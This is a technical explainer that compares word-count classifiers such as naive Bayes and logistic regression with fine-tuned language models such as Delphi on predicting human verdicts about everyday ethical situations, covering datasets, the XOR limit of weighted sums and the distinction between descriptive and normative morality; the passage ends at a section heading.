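# Can pre-trained and fine-tuned language models judge everyday ethical situations better than classical statistical classifiers?

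## What is a machine asked to do when it judges an everyday situation?

Machine moral judgement is the use of a computer program to predict how people would judge an action described in a short text. Most people call "helping a friend" good but "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. A program that handles both has to return opposite verdicts, even though the second text contains all of the first. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues use this pair in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* to introduce Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human moral judgements.

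In a moral judgement task, a program receives a short text about an action and has to predict the verdict that people gave on it. There are two main ways to build such a program. The older one represents a text by counting its words or averaging lists of numbers that stand for them, then fits a simple statistical classifier to examples that people have already judged. The newer one starts from a language model, a program that has learned to predict missing or following words in a large amount of general text, and trains it further on the judged examples. Whether language models judge better depends partly on what counts as success.

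### Forms of the task

In the simplest version of the task, the machine judges an action as wrong or not wrong. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. In its commonsense section, a narrator describes something they did, and the program predicts whether they clearly should not have done it. Picking up a penny from the street is usually acceptable, but taking the cash from a wallet lying there is not. The label "not wrong" applies to both a kind act and brushing one's teeth. Other sections use the same two answers for narrower questions, such as whether "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is a reasonable excuse for refusing to walk someone's dog.

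Delphi sorts an action into one of three classes, positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual), and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". Jiang and colleagues considered the line between positive and discretionary unclear in many cases, and for one of their scores they merged the two classes, leaving two answers. Delphi also takes statements, such as "women cannot be scientists", and answers yes or no according to whether society in general would agree.

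Other tasks require a comparison. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) paired actions at random to make 10,000 simple dilemmas, and asked crowdworkers which action in each pair was less ethical. In one pair, one action was telling a mother and grandmother to try to keep their toddler quiet in a library, and the other was putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five crowdworkers who judged this pair thought the remark in the library was worse.

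A program can compare items by giving each one a score. Hendrycks and colleagues did this for a related question, which of two events is more pleasant. Their program gives each event s a score U(s). The training penalty for each pair is −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the event that people preferred, s₂ is the other event, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred event scores two points higher and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the program to reduce the total penalty, which pushes the scores towards the order that people gave.

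The longest texts come from the other half of SCRUPLES, about 32,000 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The program has to predict who is at fault: the author, the other party, everybody or nobody. A fifth answer is for stories that leave out too much information. In one anecdote, the author cut off a door-to-door salesperson with "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven people who voted blamed the salesperson.

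### Where the verdicts come from

An example's label is the verdict attached to it. Most labels come from crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, or from internet forum users.

For the short ETHICS scenarios, Hendrycks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The longer scenarios are forum posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. The researchers wanted clear cases, and the labels are meant for normal circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

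Lourie and colleagues kept the divisive cases because they also wanted to predict disagreement over labels. Forum members vote by writing an abbreviation in a comment. The researchers extracted these votes with pattern-matching rules and recorded the count for each answer. The median anecdote has eight votes.

Jiang and colleagues took the labels in Delphi's main training set from several existing collections, including part of ETHICS. They released the merged set as a record of particular participants' judgements, without endorsing those judgements as correct.

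### What a match with the labels establishes

That disclaimer rests on a distinction from moral philosophy. Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* separate a descriptive sense of "morality", which concerns what people judge to be right, from a normative sense, which concerns what is right. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Delphi article, gives "people think abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a descriptive claim and "abandoning babies is bad" as an example of a normative one. What people judge to be right can differ from what is right. Smoking in enclosed spaces, for example, was once accepted in much of the world even though it did harm.

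The labels record what people judged, so a program that reproduces them has succeeded at a descriptive task. Concluding that its verdicts are right requires a further premise, such as that the people who supplied the labels were right. Hendrycks and colleagues blur this distinction a little when they write that ETHICS tests knowledge of what should be, as opposed to what is, and cite the philosopher David Hume on the difference. The questions contain the word "should", but the answer key still records what crowdworkers and forum users thought.

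*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), a reply to the first version of the Delphi paper, describes the limit in terms of probability. Training fits a function p(j | s), the probability of judgement j given a description s of a situation. If the fit is excellent, even for situations outside the training data, p gives roughly the spread of answers we would get by polling the population the original labellers came from, and there is no reason to expect it to do more than mimic that population.

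They also object that some of the labels are not moral judgements. Drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" because it is unhealthy, and "should I do my homework?" could equally be a question about one's goals or one's duties. In the journal article, Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection by citing moral psychologists who see no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. This defence seems fair for judgements about rudeness but weaker for those about allergies.

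Talat and colleagues go further and argue that a program like Delphi cannot stay descriptive, because giving a verdict on a new situation is already a form of prescribing. Jiang and colleagues reply that one can interpret Delphi's output like the results of the World Values Survey, which has collected moral views in many countries since 1981. The social scientists who run the survey publish the dominant answers without endorsing them. The comparison works for a researcher who knows where Delphi's labels came from, but less well for someone who types in a question and gets back "it's wrong". Delphi's reply leaves out the population and the share that gave each answer, which a survey table includes. This part of the dispute is about the effect of issuing verdicts, and neither side claims that agreement with the labels proves a verdict right.

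### Judgement and reasoning

A verdict can also match the labels without any reasoning behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes reasoning as explicit thinking in which a person, guided by an assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. It contrasts this with acting on impulse or instinct. In one of its examples, a medical researcher notices that a person is ill and that treating them would take resources away from research on which future patients depend. Noticing both facts does not settle what to do, so the researcher has to weigh them.

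Everyday cases can have the same structure. When someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, a norm against lying conflicts with a norm against hurting people one loves. Moral reasoning about this case means identifying these considerations and weighing them to reach a verdict.

Suppose most people call such a lie acceptable, and a program does too. The program may have done something like weighing the two norms, or it may have given that answer because "protect" mostly occurs in training sentences that people approved of. Its score is the same either way. Human verdicts are open to a similar doubt, since people asked to justify a moral intuition often can't give a reason for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. A lack of reasoning would therefore not by itself make a machine's verdict unlike a human one, but it would affect what one can infer from the verdict.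 In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) count the focus on predicting verdicts among the main shortcomings of existing tests.

### How a program learns the task

Before training, researchers divide the labelled examples into a training set, from which the program learns, and a test set, which they hold back until the end so that the program cannot do well merely by memorising answers. SCRUPLES has 27,766 anecdotes for training, 2,500 for comparing versions of a program during development, and 2,500 for testing. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the program's verdict matches the label. An accuracy figure applies only to situations like those in the test set.

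A score also means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. With two equally common answers this is 50%, but it can be much lower. For questions about justice, Hendrycks and colleagues grouped related examples and counted a group as correct only if every verdict in it was right, so flipping a coin for each verdict in a group of four would succeed 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6%. When some answers are more common than others, always giving the most common one can score well above random guessing. Random guessing among the five answers in SCRUPLES would match one vote in five, but a program that always blamed the other party would match 54.4% of the individual votes in the development set (the 2,500 anecdotes for comparing versions of a program).

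Text must be converted to numbers before a model can learn from it. The crudest method, a bag of words, counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order, so "I woke the baby to feed the dog" and "I woke the dog to feed the baby" come out identical. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, often a few hundred, learned from the words it occurs with in a large body of text. Words with similar surroundings, such as "rude" and "impolite", get similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a text gives one vector for the whole text, but this also loses the word order. And because each word's vector is fixed, "spread" has the same vector in "spread fake news" as in "spread butter on toast".

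With a contextual representation, the list of numbers for a word changes with the surrounding text. Current language models mostly compute these lists with a transformer, a type of neural network. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts its settings (parameters). A transformer starts with a list of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one) and includes information about the token's position. Each layer then adds to every list a weighted average of information from other tokens. For token i, it adds Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the network computes vⱼ from the list for token j, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 and depend on the tokens involved. The list for "news" can thus take in information from "fake", and then from "spread" and "helping" as well.

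The model's parameters start as random numbers. In pre-training, developers hide words in a large body of text, or cut the text off, and adjust the parameters to make the original words more probable. They add no moral labels at this stage. Ordinary text contains many betrayals, apologies and broken promises, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not think it obvious in advance that a model would learn much from it about what people should do.

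Fine-tuning trains a pre-trained model further on labelled examples of a particular task. In the notation of Talat and colleagues, it adjusts the parameters to raise Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ), the sum over all training examples of the log probability of the human judgement. Developers can fine-tune in several rounds, each starting from the model that the previous round produced. Layered training is pre-training followed by one or more such rounds, and Delphi was trained this way.

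Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user describes the task, perhaps with a few solved examples, and takes the text the model generates as its judgement. Chat assistants have usually also gone through post-training, in which developers train a pre-trained model on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Those ratings probably reflect the raters' moral preferences, as when they give a cruel reply a low rating. So even a chat model that was never fine-tuned on a moral judgement dataset has learned something from human approval and disapproval.

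### "Purely statistical" methods

Language models are statistical, like the older classifiers, because pre-training and fine-tuning both fit probabilities to data. It is therefore misleading to call only the older classifiers "purely statistical", as people sometimes do. Jiang and colleagues write in the 2021 paper that any modern data-driven deep learning system learns by capturing statistically dominant patterns, and they attribute some of Delphi's biases to this.

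A word-count classifier and Delphi both learn from examples. A different kind of approach is to write rules in logical form and have a program apply them. Jiang and colleagues consider such systems brittle when the inputs are as varied as real life, and they describe the success of modern AI as almost entirely driven by examples.

Language models and classical classifiers differ mainly in what they have learned before they are given the task. A classifier over word counts learns only from the task's labelled examples, so if "plagiarise" never occurs in them, it has no basis for treating the word as good or bad. A language model's pre-training text almost certainly contains the word, near others such as "cheating" and "expelled".

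Word vectors also come from general text, sometimes a great deal of it, which makes this contrast less sharp. The vectors that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their simple baseline came from 840 billion tokens, while BERT, an early transformer language model that they fine-tuned, was trained on about 3 billion, so the quantity of general text cannot be the whole difference. With averaged word vectors, general text supplies one fixed list of numbers per word, and the classifier must learn how to judge combinations of words from the task labels alone. In a pre-trained transformer, general text has also shaped the parameters that combine the words. A classifier needs enough judged examples to learn that "spread fake news" outweighs the usual approval of "helping a friend". A language model may have learned something similar from ordinary prose before it was trained on any moral labels.

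## How does a classical text classifier reach a moral verdict?

Most classical classifiers assign a number to each word, add up the numbers for the words in a text, and turn the total into a verdict. The methods differ mainly in where the numbers come from. Some use a list compiled by hand, and others calculate the numbers from judged examples, sometimes using word vectors. For some sets of sentences, a few lines of algebra can prove that no choice of numbers gives the right verdict for every sentence.

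### Moral word lists

A moral word list sorts words into categories, and a program counts the words in a text that belong to each. The simplest categories are positive and negative. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, describe a general-purpose list of 6,885 words with "admirable" on the positive side and "cheat" on the negative side. A program could use this list to label an action wrong whenever its description contains more negative words than positive ones. O'Connor (2024) points out in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification* that counting keywords this way is a weighted sum. Here each negative word has a weight of 1, each positive word −1, and every other word 0.

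Word lists for moral language usually follow moral foundations theory, which traces people's moral intuitions to a few basic concerns. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) gives the original five as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The word "deceive", for example, might add one to a text's count for loyalty. The counts suggest which concerns the text raises, but not whether the action was wrong. A verdict needs a further step, such as a classifier that takes the five counts as input.

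Word lists need no training, and anyone can check which words produced a score. Their main weakness is coverage. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three widely used lists of nearly 600, over 2,000 and about 3,200 words. The first two share only 281 words, less than half of the shorter list, and 89.5% of the words in the longest list appear in neither of the others. One list includes "deify" but not "deified". A single match can also decide the result. For example, a 140-word post counted as being about authority because "refuse" occurs in it once. The people who compile a list can build their assumptions into it. The second list assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care, so two posts that differ only in which parent they mention get different scores.

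### Weights from judged examples

Naive Bayes calculates its weights from a training set. For each verdict, the program estimates how common the verdict is and how often each word occurs in the texts that received it. Given a new text, it computes

log P(verdict) + Σ log P(word | verdict)

for each verdict, where the sum runs over the words in the text, and picks the verdict with the highest total. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another once the verdict is fixed. Without this assumption, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the program would have to estimate a probability for every possible combination of words, which would take "impossibly large training sets".

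With two verdicts, we can subtract one total from the other to get a single score. Each word then contributes log [P(word | wrong) / P(word | not wrong)], which is positive if the word is more typical of wrong actions. A word that never occurs under one of the verdicts would have zero probability under that verdict and would rule it out, whatever else the text contained. The usual remedy is to add one to every count. The program skips words that are missing from the whole training set.

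Lourie and colleagues calculated the same ratio, without the logarithm, for the main verbs in their simple dilemmas. "Lying" was the main verb of the worse action 132 times and of the better action 48 times, a ratio of 2.75, which would give it a naive Bayes weight of about 1.01. But "helping" was also more common in the worse action, by 162 to 84, so it would get a weight of about 0.66 in the same direction. "Visiting", "inviting" and "caring" were also more common in the worse action.

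These verbs probably look bad because of how people wrote the examples. The actions come from the titles of forum posts, and some titles describe a refusal, such as "not offering to pick up my friend". A count of main verbs leaves out the "not". The weights therefore describe how words were used in this collection and don't show that helping is wrong. Only 23 of the 1,520 verbs in the training set were significantly associated with either class, so most verbs carry little information by themselves.

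Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum, but it finds the weights differently. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, write the score as

z = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the text, wᵢ is the word's weight, and b is the bias, a starting score that is the same for every text. The probability of the verdict "wrong" is σ(z), where σ again maps the score to the range from 0 to 1. This probability is above 0.5 exactly when z is above 0, so the program answers "wrong" if z is positive and "not wrong" otherwise.

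As an example with invented weights, suppose the bias is −0.4 and the weights are 1.6 for "lied", −1.3 for "protect" and −0.3 for "friend". The words "I", "to", "my" and "myself" each have a weight of 0.

| Sentence | Score z | P(wrong) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I lied to my friend | −0.4 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 0.9 | 0.71 | wrong |
| I lied to protect my friend | −0.4 + 1.6 − 1.3 − 0.3 = −0.4 | 0.40 | not wrong |
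| I lied to my friend to protect myself | −0.4 + 1.6 − 0.3 − 1.3 = −0.4 | 0.40 | not wrong |

The word "protect" lowers the total by 1.3 regardless of who benefits. This makes the second verdict look as if the program had weighed honesty against protecting someone, but it also gives the third sentence the same score, even though many people would judge that lie more harshly.

Logistic regression starts from arbitrary weights and changes them in small steps to make the human verdicts in the training set more probable. It adjusts all the weights together, whereas naive Bayes calculates each one separately. If "lied" and "cheated" often occur in the same texts, naive Bayes counts much of the same evidence twice, while logistic regression can divide the weight between them. This is one reason logistic regression is often more accurate. Logistic regression also extends easily to comparisons such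 as the dilemmas, for which Lourie and colleagues used the difference between the two actions' scores.

A random forest uses many decision trees instead of word weights. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a text. The first question might be whether "lied" occurs, and if it does, the next might be whether "protect" occurs. Each path ends in the verdict that was most common among the training examples that followed it. The trees differ because the training procedure chooses each question from a random selection of words, and often gives each tree a random sample of the examples too. The forest combines the results of all its trees to reach a verdict.

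### Averaged word vectors

A classifier can also work from the average of the vectors of the words in a text. If v(word) is a word's vector and n is the number of words, the average is v̄ = (1/n) Σ v(word). Logistic regression then learns one weight for each position in the vector. If u is the list of these weights, the score is

z = b + u · v̄ = b + (1/n) Σ u · v(word)

where the dot means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. The right-hand side is again a sum over words. Each word has the weight u · v(word), divided by the length of the text.

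A classifier that uses word vectors gives a weight to every word that has a vector, even if the word never occurs in the training set. If "rude" occurs there and "impolite" does not, "impolite" still gets a weight close to that of "rude" because their vectors are similar. Vectors can also extend word lists. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that represents each moral foundation by the average vector of a few "seed words" and measures how close a text's average vector is to it. A form like "deified" then doesn't need to be on the list, though someone still has to choose good seed words.

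Averaging also dilutes the informative words. In *Contextualized moral inference*, Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) sorted short descriptions of behaviour into moral categories such as honest or disloyal, testing several inputs with the same classifiers. In each of their three collections, the vector of the main verb alone gave better results than the average of all the word vectors. In the largest, with 500 descriptions and ten categories, mean accuracy was about 30% with the verb and 13% with the average. They suggest that a verb such as "to kill" is often a strong enough signal without its object.

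### Two sentences with the same words

Sometimes the verdict depends on the object of the verb. Most people would accept "I killed a bear to save a child" and condemn "I killed a child to save a bear". Like the earlier sentences about the baby and the dog, these two have identical word counts, so any program that receives only the counts must return the same verdict for both. This applies to word lists, naive Bayes, logistic regression, random forests and even large neural networks when their only input is word counts. The averages of the sentences' word vectors are also identical, because the order of addition does not change a sum. More training data would not help, because counting and averaging both discard the word order that distinguishes the two sentences.

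Counting pairs of neighbouring words preserves some of the order. These are the pairs in the two sentences:

- First sentence: "I killed", "killed a", "a bear", "bear to", "to save", "save a", "a child".
- Second sentence: "I killed", "killed a", "a child", "child to", "to save", "save a", "a bear".

The two sentences share six of their seven word pairs. Only "bear to" and "child to" differ, so the scores differ by w(bear to) − w(child to). A classifier could get both verdicts right by giving "child to" a high weight, but neither pair contains any information about killing, and the same weight would count against "I taught a child to swim".

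Sequences of three words work better here because they include "killed a bear" and "killed a child". But they can't link "killed" to "child" in "killed a small child". Longer sequences are also rarer, so the classifier has fewer examples from which to learn their weights. Lourie and colleagues allowed longer sequences when they tuned logistic regression on their dilemmas, but the best version used only single words and pairs.

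### Helping a friend and helping a thief

A weighted sum can also fail when the texts contain different words. Suppose people consider it fine to help a friend or hinder a thief, and wrong to hinder a friend or help a thief. Let b stand for the bias plus the weight of "a", which occurs once in each phrase. To match all four verdicts, the weights would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Helping a friend: b + w(helping) + w(friend) ≤ 0
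- Hindering a thief: b + w(hindering) + w(thief) ≤ 0
- Hindering a friend: b + w(hindering) + w(friend) > 0
- Helping a thief: b + w(helping) + w(thief) > 0

Adding the first two conditions gives 2b + w(helping) + w(hindering) + w(friend) + w(thief) ≤ 0. Adding the last two shows that the same sum must be greater than 0. These contradict each other, so no set of weights fits all four verdicts.

The proof covers word lists, naive Bayes and logistic regression on word counts, since they all add up word weights. It also covers logistic regression on averaged vectors, because all four phrases have three words and dividing every word weight by three does not remove the contradiction. The same contradiction arises if the classifier uses pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. For "helping a thief", it would add the weights of "helping a" and "a thief".

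This is a version of the old "exclusive or" (XOR) problem. XOR is true when exactly one of two statements is true. *The XOR Problem*, a textbook chapter, describes it as the simplest true-or-false function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute. A single-layer perceptron is an early neural network that, like logistic regression, classifies inputs by their weighted sum. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, credit Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with the general result that such a network can classify every example correctly only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, separates the two classes.

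In practice, how much accuracy this limitation loses depends on the data. A weighted sum can fit any three of the four verdicts, so if hardly anyone writes about helping thieves, a classifier that gets this case wrong loses little accuracy. Many other contrasts are easy to fit. For example, a weighted sum can separate "helping a friend" from "helping a friend spread fake news", the pair used to introduce Delphi, by giving "fake" a large enough weight.

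Hendrycks and colleagues found that averaged word vectors did poorly on ETHICS, and suggested that the dataset is too difficult for models that ignore word order. Word order may well be part of the reason, but the friend and thief example suggests that their baseline would also be held back by adding up the contributions of separate words, even on examples where order makes no difference.

### Repairs and their cost

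The most direct way to fix the second problem is to add an interaction feature, which is 1 when two particular words both occur and 0 otherwise. Suppose we set the bias to −1 and every single-word weight to 0, then add one feature for "helping" and "thief" and another for "hindering" and "friend", each with a weight of 2. The two wrong actions now score 1 and the two acceptable ones score −1.

Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar fix for negation, which attaches "NOT_" to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "didn't like" becomes "didn't NOT_like". In moral texts, this would give "help" and "NOT_help" separate weights, which might resolve some of the confusion over "helping" in the dilemmas.

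Decision trees can represent combinations of words without anyone listing them in advance. A tree can check for "thief" and then for "helping", with a separate verdict at the end of each of the four paths. A classifier can also use combinations through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are. One example is K(x, y) = (1 + x · y)², where x and y are the lists of word counts for two texts. Multiplying out the square produces terms for every pair of words, so the classifier behaves as if it had an interaction feature for each pair.

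None of these repairs solves the bear and child problem as long as the inputs are word counts. The two sentences have the same counts, so they have the same interaction features and follow the same path through every decision tree. To tell them apart, a classifier needs features that record word order or grammar, such as the object of "killed".

All the repairs need many more labelled examples, because what a classifier learns about one combination does not automatically carry over to another. Even a reliable weight for "helping" with "thief" would have no effect on "assisting a burglar". The SCRUPLES anecdotes used for training contain 59,605 distinct words, which could form nearly 1.8 billion pairs, or about 64,000 for every anecdote. Jurafsky and Martin note that a program can save space by creating features only for combinations that occur in the training set. But the classifier then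 has no weight for any other combination, and one or two occurrences give little basis for setting a weight. "Helping" is the main verb in only 246 of the actions that make up the training dilemmas, and those are spread across friends, sisters, cousins and everyone else who might be helped.

Trees run into the same shortage because each question divides the examples into smaller groups. The best random forest that Lourie and colleagues found for the anecdotes split only groups of at least 230 examples. It also used only words and short phrases that occur in at least a quarter of the anecdotes, the strictest cutoff the search allowed. That cutoff almost certainly excludes "thief", so this forest could not have learned anything about helping a thief.

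Word vectors reduce the problem somewhat because "thief" and "burglar" have similar vectors, and a kernel method or forest can take the average of a text's word vectors as input. But averaging mixes the verb with its object, and the practitioner still has to choose in advance how the classifier can transform the input. *Breaking Through*, a textbook chapter on multilayer neural networks, describes this as the main difference between kernel methods and neural networks, which learn the transformation from data.

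### Where simple classifiers are useful

A simple classifier's weights are easy to inspect. Anyone can list the words that pushed a text towards "wrong" and see how much each one contributed, as in the table of invented weights above. The explanation is exact because the score is the sum of those contributions. An odd weight can also reveal something about the data, as "helping" does in SCRUPLES. Averaged vectors are a little harder to inspect, because the program first has to calculate each word's weight from its vector. Random forests are harder still because they combine many trees.

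Classical classifiers also need little computing power to train. Naive Bayes only has to count words, in a single pass through the training set. Lourie and colleagues trained all their simple models on ordinary processors, without the graphics card they used for language models. The work took 1.4 hours for the dilemmas and 19.6 hours for the much longer anecdotes, with 32 processes running at once. Most of that time probably went on searching for good settings, since they tried many versions of each model and tested each one four times on different parts of the training set. Training one finished classifier would take far less time.

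These classifiers' limits make them useful for checking a dataset. If a classifier can score high using only word counts, a language model's high score on the same test is weak evidence that it can do more than respond to vocabulary. Lourie and colleagues included their simple models partly for this purpose. They also tested a program that received only features of style, such as punctuation and sentence length, and another that chose between two actions by the length of their descriptions.

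A low score is harder to interpret. The verdicts may depend on word order or combinations of words, but the training set may also have been too small or the program may have had a bug. To guard against bugs, Lourie and colleagues first confirmed that their simple models could perfectly fit an artificially easy dataset. On the real data, logistic regression picked up part of the pattern in the short dilemmas, while the simple models did poorly on the anecdotes. Lourie and colleagues attribute the poor results to the structure of the anecdotes. Several people act in them, for reasons that depend on circumstances, so individual words reveal less about who was at fault.

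## How does layered training reach a moral verdict?

In layered training, the moral labels come last. Delphi's training had three stages. Google first pre-trained T5-11B, a transformer with 11 billion parameters, on web text. Lourie, Le Bras, Bhagavatula and Choi then fine-tuned it on common-sense questions to make UNICORN. Finally, Jiang and colleagues made Delphi by fine-tuning UNICORN on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their merged set of 1.7 million moral judgements. They released a preprint in 2021 and published the journal article in 2025, so Delphi's design is older than today's chat assistants.

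### The same objective at every stage

T5 treats every task as turning one text into another. Raffel and colleagues, who describe the model in *Exploring the limits of transfer learning with a unified text-to-text transformer* (2020), removed short stretches from web pages and trained the network to write the missing words. From the sentence "She lied to protect her friend, and he never forgave her", this procedure might produce:

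- Input: "She lied to (gap 1) her friend, and he (gap 2) her."
- Target: "(gap 1) protect (gap 2) never forgave"

If x is the damaged text, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target, and θ stands for all the network's parameters, the training penalty is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Each term is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct next token. After "He stole from his grandmother and felt", web pages probably continue with "guilty" more often than with "proud", and a network that has learned this difference gets a lower penalty. Google also mixed some labelled tasks into pre-training, such as translation and summarising, but none required a moral verdict.

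UNICORN was trained on six sets of common-sense questions. In one set, the model picks the most likely of four continuations of a short text. Another covers everyday physics, and a third covers people's motives and reactions. Jiang and colleagues chose UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on facts of this kind. For example, someone who doesn't know that a live socket is dangerous can't see what is wrong with telling a child to touch one with a coin.

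For the Norm Bank, the penalty has the same form:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log p_θ(yₙ,ₜ | xₙ, yₙ,₁, …, yₙ,ₜ₋₁)

Here xₙ is the nth situation and yₙ is the human judgement written as text. This round uses different data and starts from UNICORN's parameters, but the training is otherwise unchanged.

A transformer trained this way can fit the friend and thief example, which no weighted sum of words can. After averaging in information from other tokens, each layer passes every token's list through a small network that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose h is 1 when a text involves helping and t is 1 when it involves a thief, and each is 0 otherwise. Then max(0, h + t − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. This is the interaction feature that someone using logistic regression would have to add by hand. In a trained transformer, h and t would depend on the words' lists of numbers, so a unit that responds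 to "helping a thief" could also respond to "assisting a burglar". The lists also depend on word order, so the two sentences about killing a bear and killing a child can get different scores. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi's answers but not its internal computations, so their tests don't show whether it reaches a particular verdict this way.

### From query to verdict

Given the query "helping a friend spread fake news", the program first adds a short tag that marks the input as a single item rather than a pair to compare. Statements such as "women cannot be scientists" get the same tag as descriptions of actions, so only the wording distinguishes the two types. Jiang and colleagues report in the preprint that using a separate tag for each type gave similar results.

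The program then splits the text into tokens. One half of T5, the encoder, computes a contextual representation of each token. The other half, the decoder, writes the answer one token at a time, using the encoder's lists and whatever it has already written. For this query it produces a code for the negative class, followed by the phrase "it's bad". By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(class, phrase | query) = p(class | query) × p(phrase | query, class)

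Delphi writes the phrase after the class, so the phrase cannot have helped to determine the class. A phrase like "it's rude" is a more specific verdict rather than a reason for the negative one. Delphi writes no intermediate steps in which it might compare loyalty to a friend with the harm of false news.

The class label also doesn't show how confident the model is. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose between possible next sentences of a story. They scored each sentence by subtracting the probability of the negative class from that of the positive class, and preferred the sentences with the highest scores. With invented probabilities of 0.03 for positive, 0.07 for discretionary and 0.90 for negative, the score would be −0.87. A less clear case might score −0.10 and still be labeled negative.

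### What the Norm Bank contains

The Norm Bank has four main sources. Social Chemistry, by far the largest, takes its situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb for each situation, supplying both an action and a verdict on it, such as "it's rude" to be "running the blender at 5am". Social Chemistry contains 292,000 of these rules for 104,000 situations.

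Moral Stories contains short narratives in which crowdworkers described one action that follows a given norm and another that breaks it. Each action is labeled according to which of the two the writer was asked to produce. The short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS have the labels described earlier. The Social Bias Inference Corpus contains online posts that people marked as offensive or inoffensive, and Jiang and colleagues turned each post into the action of saying or posting it.

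The researchers then rewrote the material in several formats. One item from Moral Stories is "Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags". A longer version adds that Mike failed a big test and is frustrated, and the longest adds that he wants to release his frustration physically. Each of the three also appears as a question, which makes six training examples with the same verdict. Rules from Social Chemistry supplied the statements for the yes/no format. An automatic procedure reversed the judgement in each rule, so "it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" also appeared with "it's wrong" in place of "it's okay". The correct answer to the original is "yes, it's ok" and to the reversed version "no, it's ok". The researchers also varied the grammar ("eating pizza", "ate pizza", "eat pizza") so that Delphi would depend less on the exact form of a query.

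| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank | Versions of each item | Implied number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, actions | 971,620 | 4 | 242,905 |
| Social Chemistry, yes/no statements | 477,514 | 2 | 238,757 |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 6 | 24,000 |
| ETHICS, short scenarios | 20,948 | 2 | 10,474 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | 2 | 14,121 |

The last column assumes that every item appears once in each format, which fits the counts because they all divide evenly. The yes/no statements come from the same collection of rules as the Social Chemistry actions, so they add few, if any, new judgements. On this estimate, the 1.7 million examples contain roughly 290,000 separately judged actions. The total also includes 28,296 comparisons from SCRUPLES, which Jiang and colleagues used in training but mostly left out of their analysis.

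About 87% of the examples come from Social Chemistry. It is also the only one of the four main sources in which workers wrote the phrases Delphi learns to produce. For the other three, the researchers derived the phrases from class labels, in some cases by sampling from a list they had written. When Delphi answers "it's rude" instead of "it's bad", the distinction probably comes from Social Chemistry's workers.

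### Training and scoring

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi for 400,000 updates of 16 examples each, or 6.4 million examples in total, which is between four and five passes through the training set. Inputs could be up to 512 tokens long and answers up to 128. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the parameters, was 0.0001. They chose this rate after trying five rates and two batch sizes, and they used the validation set to decide when to stop training. Four passes took about 72 hours on Google's specialised processors.

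Anyone who wants to repeat the work in *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment* can find the fine-tuning scripts in a public code repository maintained by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues. They share the Norm Bank with people who fill in a request form, and the trained models with people who contact the lead researcher.

The 92.8% accuracy usually quoted for Delphi is the average of two human evaluations in the preprint's table of results. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible, and the majority vote decided. They accepted 91.2% of its phrases about 1,000 actions and 94.3% of those about 1,000 yes/no statements. This test differs slightly from matching a hidden label, because a worker who sees an answer first may accept it even if they would have given another.

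Agreement with the labels depends heavily on the number of classes. Delphi matches 80.4% of the labels for actions in the validation set when positive, discretionary and negative are separate classes, and 93.5% when positive and discretionary are merged. So about two-thirds of its three-class errors come from confusing good actions with merely permissible ones. Jiang and colleagues give the example of eating apples, which is good but has no strong moral implications.

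### What pre-training supplies

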